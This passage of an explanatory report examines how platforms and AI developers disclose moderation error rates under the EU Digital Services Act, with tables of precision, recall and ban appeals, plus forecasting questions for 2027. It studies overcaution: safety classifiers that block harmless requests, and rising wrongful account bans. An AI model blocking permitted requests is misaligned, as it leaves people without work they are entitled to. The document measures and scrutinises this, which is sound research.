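The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* called what platforms had published under this rule "essentially meaningless". A common template now includes accuracy, precision and recall, and an explanation of how the company calculated them. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) attributes the template to inconsistent reports, which had made services hard to compare.

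The largest platforms first used it for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the results for eight of them, including these.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
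| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is almost useless here. If about 1% of posts break the rules, a filter that removes nothing is 99% accurate, and YouTube's recall suggests that its filter comes close to removing nothing. Precision is more useful, but turning it into a false-positive rate also requires the number of harmless posts. Facebook's 96% looks better than the roughly 90% Meta reported worldwide, probably because the two figures cover different removals.

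The law requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the law doesn't define accuracy. A company may therefore calculate it from user complaints, and look more accurate by granting fewer of them. The law also doesn't require a company to set a target in advance, so there may be none to judge its results against.

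One proposal is to use successful appeals as a minimum count of mistakes. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, makes a million removals, and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. That exceeds the 30,000 mistakes its target allows, no matter how many wronged users never appealed. The conclusion would be wrong only if more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken. Unrepresentative appeals can make the count understate the number of mistakes, but not overstate it. The method hasn't been tested on real records, and it can't show that a platform met its target.

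### What AI developers disclose

The EU Digital Services Act also covers parts of some AI products, but reports published under it have so far revealed little about their classifiers. In its report for 2024, OpenAI answered the question about error rates by citing a 42% improvement on an internal test of its moderation model, but gave no error rate. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* has two sentences on automated tools, refers readers to separate data files, and warns that figures may not be comparable between periods. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai and calls the reporting template "not always suitable" for such a service.

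Disclosure may improve in 2027. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, which requires independent audits, data access for approved researchers, and more detailed reports. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that these duties start in January 2027 and clearly apply to ChatGPT's search function. Whether they also cover ordinary conversations, where safety classifiers are mostly used, is unsettled.

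Anthropic voluntarily publishes data on appeals against account bans, but not against individual blocks. The table combines data from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), a later edition of that page, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
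| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in every period, so a change in willingness to appeal doesn't explain the higher success rate. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues' reasoning implies that at least 0.37% of the 2026 bans were wrong, provided that the overturned bans date from the same six months and the reversals were justified. Bans can result from many things besides a classifier's flag, so these figures are weak evidence about false positives on requests.

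### Privacy, secrecy and commercial interest

Using a fixed sample of real requests requires keeping people's conversations for years, but Anthropic holds Fable 5 traffic for only 30 days. Developers could ask users for consent or have staff rewrite requests to remove personal details. Rewriting may change how suspicious a request looks, so developers should score both versions before deleting the original. They could also let an outside evaluator work on their premises and take away only the counts.

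Logs can also have gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the weapons classifiers and the logging on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for about eleven months. A sample drawn from the logs would have omitted the affected chats.

Developers have good reason to keep thresholds and test questions secret, because attackers could use them, but they can publish the result of the test without revealing either. For example, a developer could report that a classifier flagged 47 of 47,000 harmless requests at a 99% catch rate. If the catch rate seemed too sensitive to publish, an auditor could confirm privately that it was the same for both classifiers.

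Commercial interest may be harder to overcome, since a company that publishes its false-positive rate invites comparison with rivals that publish nothing. Davy recounts that experts commissioned by Facebook asked it in 2019 to release precision and recall, which it already used internally. Facebook released its first global precision figures more than six years later. If companies were required to set targets, they would set easy ones, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. They would have less room to do that if an outside body chose the catch rate and held the test set.

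### Forecasting questions for 2027

Three questions could show within about a year whether the evidence is improving.

1. **Will Anthropic, OpenAI or Google publish a controlled comparison of classifier generations by 31 December 2027?** This resolves yes if one of them reports false-positive rates on at least 10,000 harmless requests for classifiers built from two or more generations of base model, with the same policy, design, training data and catch rate. Anything less resolves no.

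2. **Will Anthropic's next flagship trigger its safeguards in under 1% of sessions at launch?** The question covers the first generally available model released in 2027 that Anthropic describes as its most capable. It resolves on the figure in the launch announcement or system card for all classifiers that block or redirect requests, and is void if Anthropic releases no such model that year or gives no figure. Fable 5's figure was under 5%. A yes would support the traffic version but not, by itself, the accuracy version.

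3. **Will OpenAI report an error rate for blocks in ordinary ChatGPT conversations under the Digital Services Act by 31 December 2027?** This resolves yes if a report covering any part of 2027 gives a numerical precision, false-positive rate or error rate for those blocks. Figures that cover only search results, shared chatbots or account bans do not count, and if OpenAI publishes no such report by the deadline, the answer is no.
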